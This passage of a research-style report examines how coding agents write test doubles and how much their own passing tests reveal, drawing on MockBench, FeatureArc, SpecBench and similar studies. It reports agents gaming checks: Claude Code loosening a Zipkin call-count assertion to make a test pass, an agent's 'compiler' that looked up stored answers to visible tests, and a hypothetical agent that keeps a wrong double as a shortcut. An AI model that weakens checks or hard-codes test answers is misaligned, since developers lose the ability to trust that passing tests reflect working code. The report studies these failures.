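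The 26% for other contributors is not a target, because people may use too many doubles or too few, and agents may have worked on code with more outside dependencies. One agent commit that Hora and Robbes list, in a project called drivly/ai, has the message "Add comprehensive unit tests for functions.do SDK" and introduced a double named `mockFetch`. JavaScript programs use the `fetch` function to send web requests, and many developers would replace it in a unit test too.

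Coding agents do sometimes use test doubles they don't need. Hora and Robbes quote Kent Beck, a programmer who popularised writing tests before code, as complaining that a language model will choose a mock "even though the actual object is fine". His remark doesn't show how often this happens. Hora and Robbes write only that their result may reflect an overuse of doubles, and they leave it to future work to check which ones are unnecessary. Their method also cannot show whether the doubles behave like the real dependencies.

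### Evidence from other comparisons

An earlier experiment, Qin's *To Mock or Not to Mock* (2025), looked more directly at the choice of what to mock. It compared the decisions of OpenAI's GPT-4o with those of developers on a project that Hora and Robbes identify as Apache Dubbo, an open-source framework that lets programs call one another over a network. GPT-4o was good at identifying dependencies but often chose to mock more of them than the developers had.

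The model and the developers faced the same code, so differences in the task or the project cannot explain this result. But it comes from one project and a now-old language model, GPT-4o, which was making individual decisions instead of working as an agent. Qin calls the result over-mocking, meaning more mocking than the developers chose, but a test with an extra double may still check what it should.

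The closest later check is the Java study by Milanese and colleagues, which runs to April 2026. It covers another language and examines individual test methods instead of commits, so it is not a replication, but it avoids several of the problems above. The researchers counted calls that create a mock or spy, such as Mockito's `mock()`, so the name a programmer gives the result doesn't affect the count. They looked only at newly added test methods, about 130,000 from pull requests involving an agent and 267,000 from the rest, and compared methods of equal length within the same repository.

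Milanese and colleagues compared new tests by agents and people on nine measures, including whether a method creates mocks and how many. They detected no difference on most measures. The only difference they single out in their summary is that agents' tests more often contained an explicit check that could fail (odds ratio 1.71). They would probably have mentioned a strong preference for mocks there too. However, they warn that a result without statistical significance does not prove that two groups are equal. Their count also leaves out mocks that a test class declares once for all its methods, which is a common style in Java.

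Together, these studies make it likely that agents in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects added doubles in a larger share of their test commits than people did in 2025. They don't show whether an agent is more likely than a person to use a double when both write the same test.

### Why might agents use more doubles?

None of these studies tested a cause. Hora and Robbes suggest that tests with mocks may be easier to generate automatically. This is plausible because a double for a database takes a line or two, while a test with a real database may require the agent to start it, create tables and clear them afterwards. But Hora and Robbes did not measure how much work either kind of test takes an agent.

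The agent's workspace could have the same effect. If an agent runs without internet access, or without a password for the payment service, it has to use a double or leave that boundary untested. No measurements support this explanation, because a commit does not record what the agent could reach while it worked. Limited access could explain doubles for databases and remote services, but not doubles for ordinary code in the same project, which the agent can run anywhere. Counting the two kinds separately would help test the explanation.

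Agents may also use doubles because they give quick feedback. An agent often reruns its tests after each edit and stops when they pass, and a double that returns what the code expects makes them pass sooner. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark study by Shang and colleagues, in which three coding agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour. Shang and colleagues attribute this to the agents' reliance on failures to guide their work. A test with an outdated double can keep passing in the same way. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because the finding concerns how agents maintain tests rather than why they choose doubles. Quick feedback also doesn't easily explain the result for GPT-4o, which was deciding what to mock, not revising tests after a run.

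Another possible explanation is the training data. Language models learn from public code, where doubles are common, but copying that code would lead an agent to use doubles only about as often as people do. Training data would explain a higher rate only if models learned disproportionately from material that uses doubles heavily, such as unit testing tutorials, and none of the studies examined whether they do.

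Finally, developers sometimes ask for doubles. Home Assistant does so in its instruction file, and a request for "unit tests" of code that calls a web service may also lead an agent to write them. Hora and Robbes did not have the developers' prompts, so they could not distinguish doubles that an agent chose to write from doubles it was asked to write.

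## How accurate are the doubles that coding agents write?

Coding agents usually write doubles that run, but the values these doubles return and the calls they check often differ from those in a carefully written test. Ning and colleagues measured this in October 2026 with MockBench, which they present as the first benchmark for the quality of doubles. Almost all of the agents' finished tests passed. But in Python, only about half of the agents' mock assertions matched the reference tests, compared with about three quarters for language models that wrote the same tests in a single attempt.

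### How MockBench works

MockBench consists of 165 working tests from which the researchers removed the doubles, the stubs and the mock assertions. They kept the rest, including the outcome assertions. A model or agent has to fill in what is missing, and the removed parts serve as the reference. The 59 Java tests come from projects such as Hadoop, a system for processing large data sets. The researchers wrote the other 106 themselves, for Python projects such as Flask, a web framework, so that no model could have seen these tests in training.

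Ning and colleagues gave the tasks to six language models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.7-Max, DeepSeek-v4-pro and two sizes of Qwen3-Coder. Each model received the code under test and the incomplete test, and wrote one answer without running anything.

They also tested the coding agents Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which is much simpler than the other two. Each agent had up to five minutes to look through the project's files, run the test, read the errors and revise its answer. All three used DeepSeek-v4-pro, so comparing them with DeepSeek alone shows the effect of the agent, while comparing them with the average of all six models mixes that effect with differences between models.

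The agents had no internet access, and the researchers deleted the dependencies' code from the workspace. This imitates a remote service or a library whose source is unavailable. The results may not apply to doubles for code in the same project, because an agent can ordinarily read that code to see what it returns.

### Three ways to score a double

The simplest measure is the pass rate. The researchers put the new parts back into the test, ran it, and counted the share of test cases that passed.

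The fidelity measure compares the new parts with the removed ones. A program breaks each stub into five fields: the double, the method, the arguments, the type of response (such as a returned value or an error) and the value. For example, the stub for the second attempt in the bank test becomes "bank, authorize, any text and any number, return, true". A mock assertion has four fields: the double, the method, the arguments and the required number of calls. The program ignores differences in variable names and treats equivalent library functions as the same. Every field must otherwise match, so a stub with the right method but the wrong value does not count.

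Three figures summarise the matches:

`precision = matching parts / parts that the agent wrote`

`recall = matching parts / parts in the reference`

`F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`

If the reference has four mock assertions and the agent writes three, two of which match, precision is 67% (2/3), recall is 50% (2/4), and F1 is 57%. An agent can lose points by leaving out an assertion or by adding one that the reference lacks.

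The last measure is the share of seeded faults that the new test catches. The researchers had DeepSeek-v4-pro put single faults of five types into the code under test:

- Duplicated call: the code authorises a payment twice.
- Altered argument: the code looks up the wrong key in a cache.
- Dropped call: the code no longer writes an entry to the audit log.
- Forbidden call: the code deletes a record that it should leave alone.
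- Reordered calls: the code settles a payment before authorising it.

The researchers kept a fault only if the faulty code passed every outcome assertion in the reference test and failed at least one mock assertion. The reference test therefore catches every one of these faults, and the score is the share that the rebuilt test also catches. A rebuilt test gets no credit for catching a fault that the reference test misses.

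### Most finished tests pass

In Java, DeepSeek's pass rate was 44.1% on its own and between 71.2% and 88.7% inside an agent. The Java compiler rejects a program if a type, import or method name is wrong, and about 41% of DeepSeek's unaided answers failed to compile. An agent can read the compiler's error and correct the mistake.

Python is more lenient, and DeepSeek alone had a pass rate of 86.5%. Only mini-SWE-agent improved on it, with 96.0%, while OpenCode reached 82.8% and Claude Code 79.2%. The benchmark saved an agent's answer only after all its tests had passed, and nearly all of the agents' failures came from running out of time without a saved answer, not from submitting tests that failed.

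This rule also makes the near-perfect pass rate of finished tests less impressive, because an agent whose test kept failing would normally time out instead of submitting it. The pass rate mainly measures how often an agent could find some working set of doubles within five minutes.

### Agreement with the reference

Higher pass rates did not mean that the doubles were closer to the reference. The table gives average F1 scores, in percent, for the six models and three agents.

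| What the model or agent had to rebuild | Models alone | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Java: which dependencies to replace | 77.7 | 83.6 |
| Java: stubs | 62.4 | 68.8 |
| Java: mock assertions | 61.6 | 62.4 |
| Python: which dependencies to replace | 84.1 | 82.2 |
| Python: stubs | 67.6 | 49.5 |
| Python: mock assertions | 72.4 | 44.6 |

Choosing what to replace was the easiest part everywhere. Agents scored somewhat higher than the models on Java stubs, but this varied by agent. Claude Code scored 76.2, while mini-SWE-agent scored 60.6, slightly below the models' average. All three agents scored far below the models on Python stubs and mock assertions.

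The choice of model does not explain the gap, even though the six-model average includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may be better than DeepSeek at this task. DeepSeek alone scored 64.5 on Python stubs, but only 49.0 to 50.1 inside the agents. The next table shows the same comparison for mock assertions and seeded faults. "Rebuilt" is the recall for mock assertions.

| How DeepSeek worked | Tests passed | Mock assertions rebuilt | Seeded faults caught |
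|---|---|---|---|
| Java, alone | 44.1% | 61.2% | 68.9% |
| Java, in Claude Code | 71.2% | 59.8% | 70.7% |
| Java, in mini-SWE-agent | 88.7% | 54.0% | 64.2% |
| Java, in OpenCode | 83.1% | 45.7% | 60.0% |
| Python, alone | 86.5% | 71.8% | 97.5% |
| Python, in Claude Code | 79.2% | 46.5% | 89.8% |
| Python, in mini-SWE-agent | 96.0% | 36.6% | 69.9% |
| Python, in OpenCode | 82.8% | 42.8% | 81.9% |

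The Java rows may understate the agents' fidelity relative to DeepSeek alone, because the scores appear to cover only tests that run. The tests that DeepSeek completed alone were probably the easier ones, while the agents' scores also include harder tests that DeepSeek alone never got running.

That explanation does not work for Python. Claude Code passed fewer Python tests than DeepSeek alone, so extra hard cases should not have lowered its score. Yet it rebuilt 46.5% of the reference's mock assertions, compared with 71.8% for DeepSeek alone.

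### Why running the test does not help more

Ning and colleagues also scored each field of a stub separately, and the returned value was the hardest to get right in both languages. The method and its arguments usually appear in the code under test, where the model can copy them. The surrounding code often reveals the type of response too. For example, a block that catches a timeout suggests the dependency can raise one. The returned value is not in the code and depends on the situation the test is meant to create.

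A failed run rarely shows the agent what value a double should return either. If a double returns nothing where the code needs an object, Java reports a null pointer error. The error shows that an object is needed there, but not which status or amount it should hold. The agent can then use any value that lets the test run to the end.

For mock assertions, models and agents were better at naming the method to check than at giving its arguments or the number of calls. Arguments can be hard to get right because the code may build them from several variables or convert them to another format before the call. Where an argument was unclear, models often wrote `any()`, which accepts every argument. To get the number of calls right, a model has to follow loops and branches correctly.

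An agent can weaken such a check while repairing a test. In one task, from the request-tracing tool Zipkin, the reference test requires exactly two calls to `getCassandraVersion()`. Claude Code first wrote an assertion that expected one call, so the test failed. It then changed the assertion to `atLeastOnce()`. The test passed, but it would also pass if the code made ten calls.

The agent could have written two instead, but it could learn only how many calls the code made from the run. As in the bank example, copying that number into the assertion is safe only if the code is already correct.

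The researchers conclude that agents often give up strict checks to get tests to pass. The Zipkin case shows that this happens, but their figures do not show how often, because a finished test looks the same whether the agent deleted an assertion after a failure or never wrote it. In Java, agents had an average precision of 76.3% and recall of 53.2% on mock assertions, which fits the idea that they leave checks out. In Python, precision was also low, at 48.0%. About half of the assertions agents wrote there matched none in the reference, so omission is only part of the problem.

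### Do the weaker matches let faults through?

An assertion can differ from the reference and still catch the same faults, so F1 scores understate the quality of some tests. In Python, Claude Code reproduced fewer than half of the reference's mock assertions, but its tests caught 89.8% of the seeded faults.

GPT-5.5 shows this even more clearly. Its F1 score on Java mock assertions was only 55.5, below the models' average, because fewer than half of the assertions it wrote were in the reference. But its tests caught 90.8% of the Java faults, more than any other model's or agent's. DeepSeek on its own had an F1 score of 70.1 and caught 68.9%. GPT-5.5's additional assertions lowered its precision, but some of them probably caught faults. They may also make tests fail after harmless changes to the code, which MockBench does not measure.

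Ning and colleagues report that agents catch noticeably fewer faults than the best models alone, using GPT-5.5 as the comparison in Java. Against DeepSeek alone, the Java difference is unclear. Claude Code did slightly better and the other two agents did worse, but all of these gaps are smaller than the 10-point standard deviation across runs of DeepSeek alone. The Python results are better evidence that working inside these agents made the tests weaker, because the agents caught between 8 and 28 percentage points fewer faults than DeepSeek alone.

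These percentages cover only tests that pass, so they leave out an advantage of the agents. If the faults are spread evenly over the tasks and an unfinished test catches none, multiplying the pass rate by the share of faults caught gives a rough estimate for all tasks. By this estimate, the agents would catch more faults than DeepSeek alone in Java (50% to 57%, compared with about 30%) but fewer in Python (67% to 71%, compared with about 84%).

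A test that does not compile is hard to miss, so a developer will repair or delete it, but a passing test with a missing assertion gives no sign that anything is wrong.

### More time

The researchers repeated the agents' tasks with limits of one minute and ten minutes, in addition to the main limit of five. The average pass rate rose from 10.5% in Java and 5.5% in Python at one minute to 81.0% and 86.0% at five minutes, and to 92.4% and 91.4% at ten. This supports the view that the agents failed mostly because they ran out of time.

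Fidelity fell as the pass rate rose. When the time limit increased from five to ten minutes, the average F1 score fell from 68.8 to 61.7 for Java stubs and from 62.4 to 58.7 for Java mock assertions. The Python scores fell by one or two points. Some of this decline may come from harder tests that the agents could complete only with the longer limit, so it does not show that extra time made any particular double worse. It does suggest that a team can't expect better doubles just from letting an agent run longer.

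Most agents did not use all of the extra time. In Java, they averaged 18.4 rounds of work with a five-minute limit and 19.5 with a ten-minute limit. Once an agent's tests pass, its instructions and results give it little reason to continue.

### Ten types of error

Four evaluators sorted the mismatches from DeepSeek alone and from the three agents into ten categories. Two evaluators inspected each test independently, and their agreement was good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

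| Error | Example from the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Missing double | A test for Click, a command-line library, leaves a real helper function running |
| Real object instead of a double | A test for Apollo, a configuration service, creates an actual configuration object |
| Missing stub | A double has no prepared answer for `getUrl()` |
| Stub ignores the arguments | A stub approves every client instead of one particular client |
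| Wrong stub value | A stub returns a row of ones instead of realistic averages |
| Missing mock assertion | A Hadoop test no longer checks whether the code requested the job's status |
| Arguments too loosely checked | A Flask test checks that a call happened once, but not that it had no arguments |
| Number of calls unchecked | A test for Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, checks the latest call but would accept earlier ones |
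| Order unchecked | A test for the web crawler Crawl4AI accepts two actions in either order |
| Waiting unchecked | A test for the trading library TqSdk checks that the code called an asynchronous function, but not that it waited for it to finish |

A Java test for MyBatis, a library that connects programs to databases, illustrates a missing assertion. The code reads a date from a database statement called `cs`. The reference test contains two checks:

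```java
verify(cs).getObject(idx, ...);
verify(cs, never()).wasNull();
```

The rebuilt test contains only the first line. Both tests passed with the correct code. When the researchers duplicated the call to `getObject`, both tests failed, as they should. When they added a call to `wasNull`, only the reference test failed.

The importance of that second fault is debatable. `wasNull` only reports whether the last value was null, so an extra call would not change the date that the program returns. Trenk and Bly would keep mock assertions mainly for calls that change something outside the program, and by that rule the missing line matters little. The Hadoop checks on job status also concern calls that fetch information. A dropped audit entry or a duplicate payment is more serious, but MockBench weights every seeded fault equally.

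The wrong stub value comes from TqSdk. A function called `trma` calculates a smoothed price average with the help of another function, `ma`, which the test replaces. The reference gives the double a prepared series of numbers for each of two calls, and the agent gives it a rule that always produces ones:

```python
# Reference
mock_ma.side_effect = [ma_result, ma_result]

# Agent
mock_ma.side_effect = lambda s, n: pd.Series([1.0] * len(s))

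# In both tests
result = trma(series_input, n)
assert len(result) == len(series_data)
```

The reference series includes missing values, which are normal at the start of a moving average because there are not yet enough prices to average. If `trma` wrongly discarded missing values, the test would fail with the reference stub because the result would be too short. The same test would pass with the agent's stub, which has no missing values to discard.

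A stub that ignores its arguments can also hide a fault. Apollo can give a new configuration to selected clients before everyone else. The reference stub returns "true" for one combination of application, client address and namespace, and "false" for all others. The agent's stub returns "true" for every combination, so code that sent the wrong client address would still receive "true".

Among the tests with errors, DeepSeek on its own most often got the stubs wrong (71% of cases in Java and 69% in Python), while the agents most often got the mock assertions wrong (67% in Java and 82% in Python). Ning and colleagues describe the material as 660 failures, but 660 is also the number of tasks multiplied by the four systems, and the percentages fit much smaller groups: 7 Java and 16 Python tests for DeepSeek on its own, and 27 Java and 65 Python tests for the agents. If the groups were that small,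 the 71% means five tests out of seven. The examples are useful to anyone who reviews an agent's tests, but the exact shares are uncertain, especially for Java.

### When a real object counts as an error

Whether the first two errors in the table count as errors depends on what a tester considers good practice. In the Apollo case, the model created a real configuration object with the settings in it, while the reference uses a mock that returns them. The researchers count this as an error because the test can no longer check the calls to that object. In the Click case, they argue that using the real helper accidentally turns a unit test into an integration test, which may break when someone changes the helper.

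Many testers would prefer both versions. Trenk and Bly recommend using a real object whenever it is fast, predictable and easy to create, and a configuration object that only stores settings seems to meet these conditions. The rebuilt Click test also checks an outcome, that the command ends up with one parameter. Because the test uses the real helper, this check gives some evidence that the two pieces of code work together.

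Errors in choosing doubles were the least common kind, but they appeared in 14% to 37% of the faulty tests, depending on the language and whether DeepSeek worked alone. The fidelity scores for doubles, stubs and mock assertions all fall when an agent uses a real object where the reference uses a double, because the reference's stubs and checks for that object have no counterpart in the agent's test. An agent that followed Trenk and Bly's advice could therefore get a low score for a good test. Nobody has rescored MockBench without these cases, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap in Python they account for.

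### An older tool with the same weakness

Programs that generate stubs existed before coding agents. *StubCoder* (Zhu, 2023) presented one that uses an evolutionary algorithm. It combines names and values found near the test into many candidate stubs, runs them, and keeps changing the promising ones until the test passes. MockBench took its Java tests from the evaluation of this tool and used the tool as a baseline. For that comparison, MockBench removed only the stubs and left the doubles and mock assertions in place.

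| System | Tests passed | F1 for method | F1 for arguments | F1 for returned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StubCoder | 74.6% | 40.2 | 12.6 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek alone | 61.0% | 75.9 | 61.5 | 48.3 |
| Claude Code | 100% | 76.3 | 66.9 | 49.8 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 100% | 80.3 | 68.9 | 54.6 |

OpenCode also passed every test and had the best score for returned values, 64.4. All the AI systems were far closer to the reference than StubCoder, which can use only the names and values it has collected and so cannot build more complicated objects. The agents are a clear improvement for teams that want Java stubs written automatically.

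StubCoder made more tests pass than DeepSeek did alone, but its stubs matched the reference much less often. It searches for stubs that make a test pass, and many incorrect stubs do. This suggests that language models are not the only tools whose stubs can pass tests without being accurate. Any method that aims for a passing test can stop at a double that is just accurate enough for the test to pass.

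When the agents had only the stubs to write, they no longer had trouble with time. They also did better than DeepSeek alone on returned values, by margins that ranged from slight to clear, which is consistent with their advantage on Java stubs in the main experiment. Working inside an agent therefore hurts performance only on certain tasks, which in these results are mainly Python tasks and mock assertions.

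### The reference and the real dependency

A high fidelity score means that a double agrees with the one in the reference test, not that it behaves like the real dependency, which MockBench never runs. The researchers reviewed the reference tests for completeness and checked that they run, but a reference stub may still return something that the real service never would. For example, if a stub returned the status "ok" where a payment company sends "succeeded", an agent that correctly wrote "succeeded" would score lower than one that guessed "ok".

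The fidelity scores also lack a human baseline. Two experienced testers completing the same unfinished test would probably choose some different values and check some different calls. If their mock assertions matched only 60% of the time, the agents' score of 44.6 in Python would look much less alarming than it does against a perfect 100. The comparison between DeepSeek alone and DeepSeek inside an agent is more reliable, because both are scored against the same reference.

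That comparison involves a single model. GPT-5.5 without an agent caught more Java faults than any of the agents did, but nobody tested it inside an agent. A stronger model might loosen fewer assertions when a test fails, or it might more quickly find a loose assertion that passes.

MockBench also makes the task easier than everyday work in one respect. The code under test is correct and the outcome assertions are already in the file, so an agent that misunderstands the dependency will often find out when an assertion fails. In a real project, the agent may have written both the code and the assertions from the same misunderstanding.

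## Can an agent's own tests reveal the agent's own misunderstanding?

An agent's own test can reveal a misunderstanding only if something in the test comes from another source, such as a reply from the real service. If the agent wrote both the code and the test double from the same wrong idea, the test is about as likely to pass as if the idea were right. In the studies below, agents' own tests usually revealed little, but the results are not reported separately for tests with doubles.

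### The argument from shared belief

In the payment example, the agent misunderstood the amount and the status word and made the same errors in both `pay` and the test double, so the test passed.

A hypothetical example shows how little we learn when a test passes against an agent's own test double. Suppose an agent connects a program to 1,000 services, misreads the interfaces of 200 of them, and tests each connection with its own double. A few tests fail for unrelated reasons, such as a typo, so 95% pass whether or not the agent misread the interface. A test against the real service also passes 95% of the time when the agent has read the interface correctly, but only 5% of the time when it has not.

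| | Interface misread | Interface read correctly | Share misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| All connections | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Test with the agent's double passes | 190 | 760 | 20% |
| Test against the real service passes | 10 | 760 | 1.3% |

After a pass with the double, the chance of a misreading is still 20%. After a pass against the real service, it is about 1.3%. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

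`odds of a correct reading after a pass = odds before × (pass rate if correct / pass rate if misread)`

The odds start at 4 to 1. For the test with the double, the factor in brackets is 95/95, or 1, so the odds do not change. For the test against the real service, it is 95/5, or 19, which raises the odds to 76 to 1. Ten more tests with doubles built on the same belief would not change the odds either.

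Failures with the agent's double are just as uninformative. Of the 50 tests that fail, 10 involve a misreading, again 20%. Against the real service, 230 tests fail and 190 of them involve a misreading, so an agent that investigates one of those failures will usually have a misreading to find.

### When the argument weakens

The argument assumes that the double repeats every misreading in the code. If part of the double comes from another source, it will sometimes contradict the code, and the test will fail as it should. The next table keeps the other numbers the same and assumes that a double without the misreading works as well as the real service.

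| Share of misreadings that the double repeats | Chance of a misreading after a pass |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 11.6% |
| 25% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 3.6% |
| 0% | 1.3% |

An agent is less likely to repeat a misunderstanding from its code in a test double if it goes back to the documentation before writing the double. This helps if the original mistake was a guess or a slip. It does not help if the documentation is wrong or unclear, and the agent's code may still influence how it reads the documentation the second time.

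A second author helps to the extent that the two authors make different mistakes. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a second person did not help. A contributor to pytest, a Python testing tool, changed it to recognise virtual environments (separate folders of installed packages) by looking for a standard marker file. The change had tests and passed a review, but 23 days later it emerged that environments made with the package manager conda lack that file, so pytest was collecting tests from installed packages.

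A second AI model may add little if it only reads the finished code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked models whether finished implementations were correct, without telling them who had written the code. The models were right 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A second model might do better at writing a test double from the documentation, since that is a different task.

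A response recorded from the real service does not depend on the agent's beliefs about that service. A saved payment reply contains "succeeded" even if the agent expected a different value, so `pay` returns false and the test fails. But the recording covers only the exchange that someone saved. If the code sends a charge of 25.00 and the recorded request was for 2500, the test will not detect the difference unless it also compares the two requests.

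### How much a passing self-test says in practice

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide data in *FeatureArc* for estimating the factor in the formula. They gave ten coding agents 73 features to build in successive stages, with 263 stages in all. The agents could test their work as they liked. Hidden tests then checked each stage, but the agents did not see the results.

The agent's code passed the hidden tests in 50.4% of all stages. It passed in 52.7% of stages where the agent's last test run had passed, and in 45.2% where that run had failed. A passing self-test therefore raised the odds of correct code from 1.02 to 1.11, a factor of about 1.1. This is far closer to the factor of 1 for the shared double than to the factor of 19 for the real service.

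The low factor describes how much a reader can learn from the final pass. The tests may have been more useful to the agent while it was writing the code. If a test exposes a fault and the agent fixes it, the code improves, but the final result is a pass, the same as for a test that never exposed a fault.

*Done, But Still Working* (2026) compares kinds of self-test across 893 runs by the model Qwen3.6-27B. When the agent's first passing test came from the project file that holds the hidden tests, the patch was correct 72% of the time. When the agent had run only a script it wrote itself, the patch was correct 60% of the time, but this figure is rough because it comes from only about 45 runs (5%). The difference fits the argument, because the project's tests contain expectations that the agent did not write.

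The paper also reports that 25% to 34% of the mini-SWE-agent runs that passed a self-test did so with a faulty patch, and only 2% to 6% later reached a correct one. Cuadron and Gupta likewise conclude that agents' own tests "barely lower the chance of a miss", meaning a faulty change that the agent submits as finished.

### Do agents solve more issues when they write tests?

Researchers can test whether writing tests helps the agent itself by asking it to write more or fewer of them. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* reports such an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The researchers first examined 3,000 runs by six models in mini-SWE-agent, whose standard prompt recommends testing edge cases but does not require it.

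Models that wrote more tests did not solve more issues. GPT-5.2 created new test files in 2.4% of its runs and solved 71.8% of the issues, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence of whether writing tests helps. The researchers therefore reran four of the models with changed prompts, adding 2,000 runs.

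| Model | Change to the prompt | Issues solved before | Issues solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a new test file | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a new test file | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new test files | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new test files | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 gives the clearest result because it switched from writing no test file to writing one on 93.2% of the issues. It solved 27 issues it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved, so its total did not change. Gemini switched on only 36.8% because it already wrote tests for most issues.

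The results for Kimi and DeepSeek do not rule out a modest benefit from tests. For Kimi, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of less testing runs from 6.4 percentage points fewer solved issues to 1.2 points more. The researchers do not claim that the two approaches are equally effective, and they ran each model only once per prompt. But with less testing, Kimi used 49% fewer input tokens (the units of text that a model reads) and DeepSeek used 33% fewer.

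The experiment also does not compare testing with no testing, because an agent without new test files could still run the project's existing tests or try a line of code directly. The researchers did not count either as writing a test.

The study did not analyze tests with doubles separately. The issues concern Python projects whose code the agent can run, so many of the tests probably used real objects. Whether they did matters because the test files contained more statements that print values than assertions. For the issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 such print statements and 5 assertions. Printing a real function's result can show an agent something it didn't expect and correct its belief, but printing a double's return value shows only what the agent put there. Mocked tests would therefore probably correct fewer misunderstandings than the tests in this study, although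 nobody has run the experiment with mocked tests alone.

### Defects that the task does not mention

Patel and colleagues studied a related ability, noticing a problem that the request leaves out. They built 212 tasks from pairs of real changes in 35 open-source projects. The first change in each pair worked as intended but introduced a defect, and the second fixed the defect, typically about three months later. The agent received only the first task. Tests from the first change showed whether the agent had completed the task, and tests from the second showed whether it had avoided the defect.

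Eleven models completed an average of 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% of the tasks without the defect. Claude Opus 5 had the best result, at 24.5%. Five of the models had completed 19.9% of the tasks without the defect, but they repaired an average of 91.2% of the defects when given a description of each defect and the code that contained it.

One task involved a library that calls a function supplied by the user. The requested change made the library read that function's output twice. This works if the output is a list, but some users supplied a generator, which Python can read only once, so the second read found nothing. The fix takes one line, but all eleven models missed the problem. A test using a function that returns a list would have passed, because it would have repeated the code's assumption that the output can be read twice.

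The low percentages are not typical of everyday work. Patel and colleagues chose only cases in which human developers had also missed the defect, so the tasks are unusually hard in this respect. They also judged the finished code and did not examine the agents' own tests, with or without doubles. For mocked tests, the study supports only the narrower conclusion that agents often fail to think of a condition they could handle if someone named it. An agent is unlikely to put a condition it hasn't thought of into a double.

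Prompting agents to search for unstated edge cases and to check their solutions with a script of their own helped two of the three models that Patel and colleagues tested. The share of tasks completed without the defect rose from 18.4% to 31.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 24.5% to 32.6% for Claude Opus 5, but fell from 17.0% to 13.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.

When the same agent reviewed its finished code in a separate step, this rate rose for all three models. But the share of original tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completed fell from 84.4% without the review to 69.8% with it. So an agent can find some of its own oversights, but its corrections may break working code.

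### Knowing about a failure without mentioning it

Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, a self-published trial, suggests one reason for these oversights. Five models wrote code for ten common situations in which programs fail in production, then reviewed it. They noticed 13% of the failures that depend on how the program is deployed, but explained the failure every time when the author asked directly about the relevant condition. According to a copy the author posted on X as @KatanaLarp (2026), the trial took place in March 2026, used models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and had more than 3,700 runs.

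In one situation, the models wrote a function that retries a failed request after one second, then two, then four. If a payment service stops briefly, thousands of clients may retry on the same schedule, in waves that overload it again. The usual remedy is to randomize each wait. Reviews mentioned the problem 4% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. When asked what would happen with 1,000 clients, all the models explained the problem and recommended random waits.

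Another program loaded a whole database table into memory before exporting it to a file, but a review praised it for handling one row at a time. When asked about a table with 500 million rows, the model calculated that the program would run out of memory.

The direct questions make the contrast look larger than it is, because a question about 500 million rows gives away much of the answer. The article also does not report how often the models described a failure when the code had none, and the trial covered reviews rather than tests. Still, it suggests a simple way to improve tests that use doubles. If a programmer asks what the bank client does when the bank is slow, the agent may recall the correct error and write a stub that raises it.

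Asking the model a direct question works only if it has the relevant knowledge. Many programmers have written about overloaded servers and full memory, so a model is likely to have learned about them in training. But a small company's payment service may use a status word that appears only in its own documentation. If the agent has misread that documentation, a direct question may produce the same wrong answer with an explanation.

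### An honest mistake or a shortcut?

The mistakes so far have been honest, but an agent can also take a shortcut, as it did with the earlier key-value store that no longer stored its values. Suppose the agent learns that the real client returns "succeeded", but leaves the code comparing the result with "ok" and keeps a test double that returns "ok". The test looks the same as one written in good faith, although the record of the agent's run may show the difference. Better documentation can prevent the honest mistake but not the shortcut, which calls for checks that the agent cannot edit or has not seen.

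In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) compared how agents' code performed on tests the agents could see and on hidden tests. In 30 tasks, agents built programs such as a database or a compiler from a written specification. The visible tests covered single features, while the hidden tests combined the same features as a user would. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but often far fewer of the hidden ones, and the largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. In the most blatant case, an agent's "compiler" looked up stored answers to the visible tests, passing 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the parts worked separately but not together, as in a database that passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward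 hacking", but they say the database's agent was not cheating on purpose. The benchmark supplied the visible tests, so the results show that agents can fit code too closely to tests they are given, which is a different problem from repeating a misunderstanding in tests they write themselves.

### What agents' own tests are still good for

Defenders of agent-written tests can reply that tests do more than find misunderstandings. They also help with debugging and catch regressions, which are later changes that break working code. *REAgent* (2026), which presents a system for repairing software issues, offers some support on debugging. On average, only 23% to 46% of the generated tests were correct, meaning that they reproduced the reported bug and passed once the developers' own repair was in place. *REAgent* still found that imperfect tests improved the repairs. The experiment with changed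 prompts found no significant benefit, but *REAgent* builds its whole procedure around requirements and tests, while mini-SWE-agent leaves testing to the model.

The case for using an agent's own tests to catch regressions is stronger, because the test and the code share a mistake only where the agent misread the interface. In the made-up example, the agent read 800 of the 1,000 interfaces correctly. A mocked test of one of those can fail when someone later changes the amount or drops a call by accident. A mocked test of one of the other 200 has the agent's mistake built into it, so it fails when someone corrects the code.

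How often such protection is needed depends on the work. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, agents carried out 20 requests in a row on the same program. In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, the agent's work on a later request broke behaviour that had passed its tests. In *FeatureArc*, agents broke earlier behaviour in only 3.3% of the features whose new behaviour worked, but uncorrected earlier errors were a much larger problem. After a failed stage, the agent did not notice the error in 94.9% of later stages, and its tests rarely returned to earlier stages.

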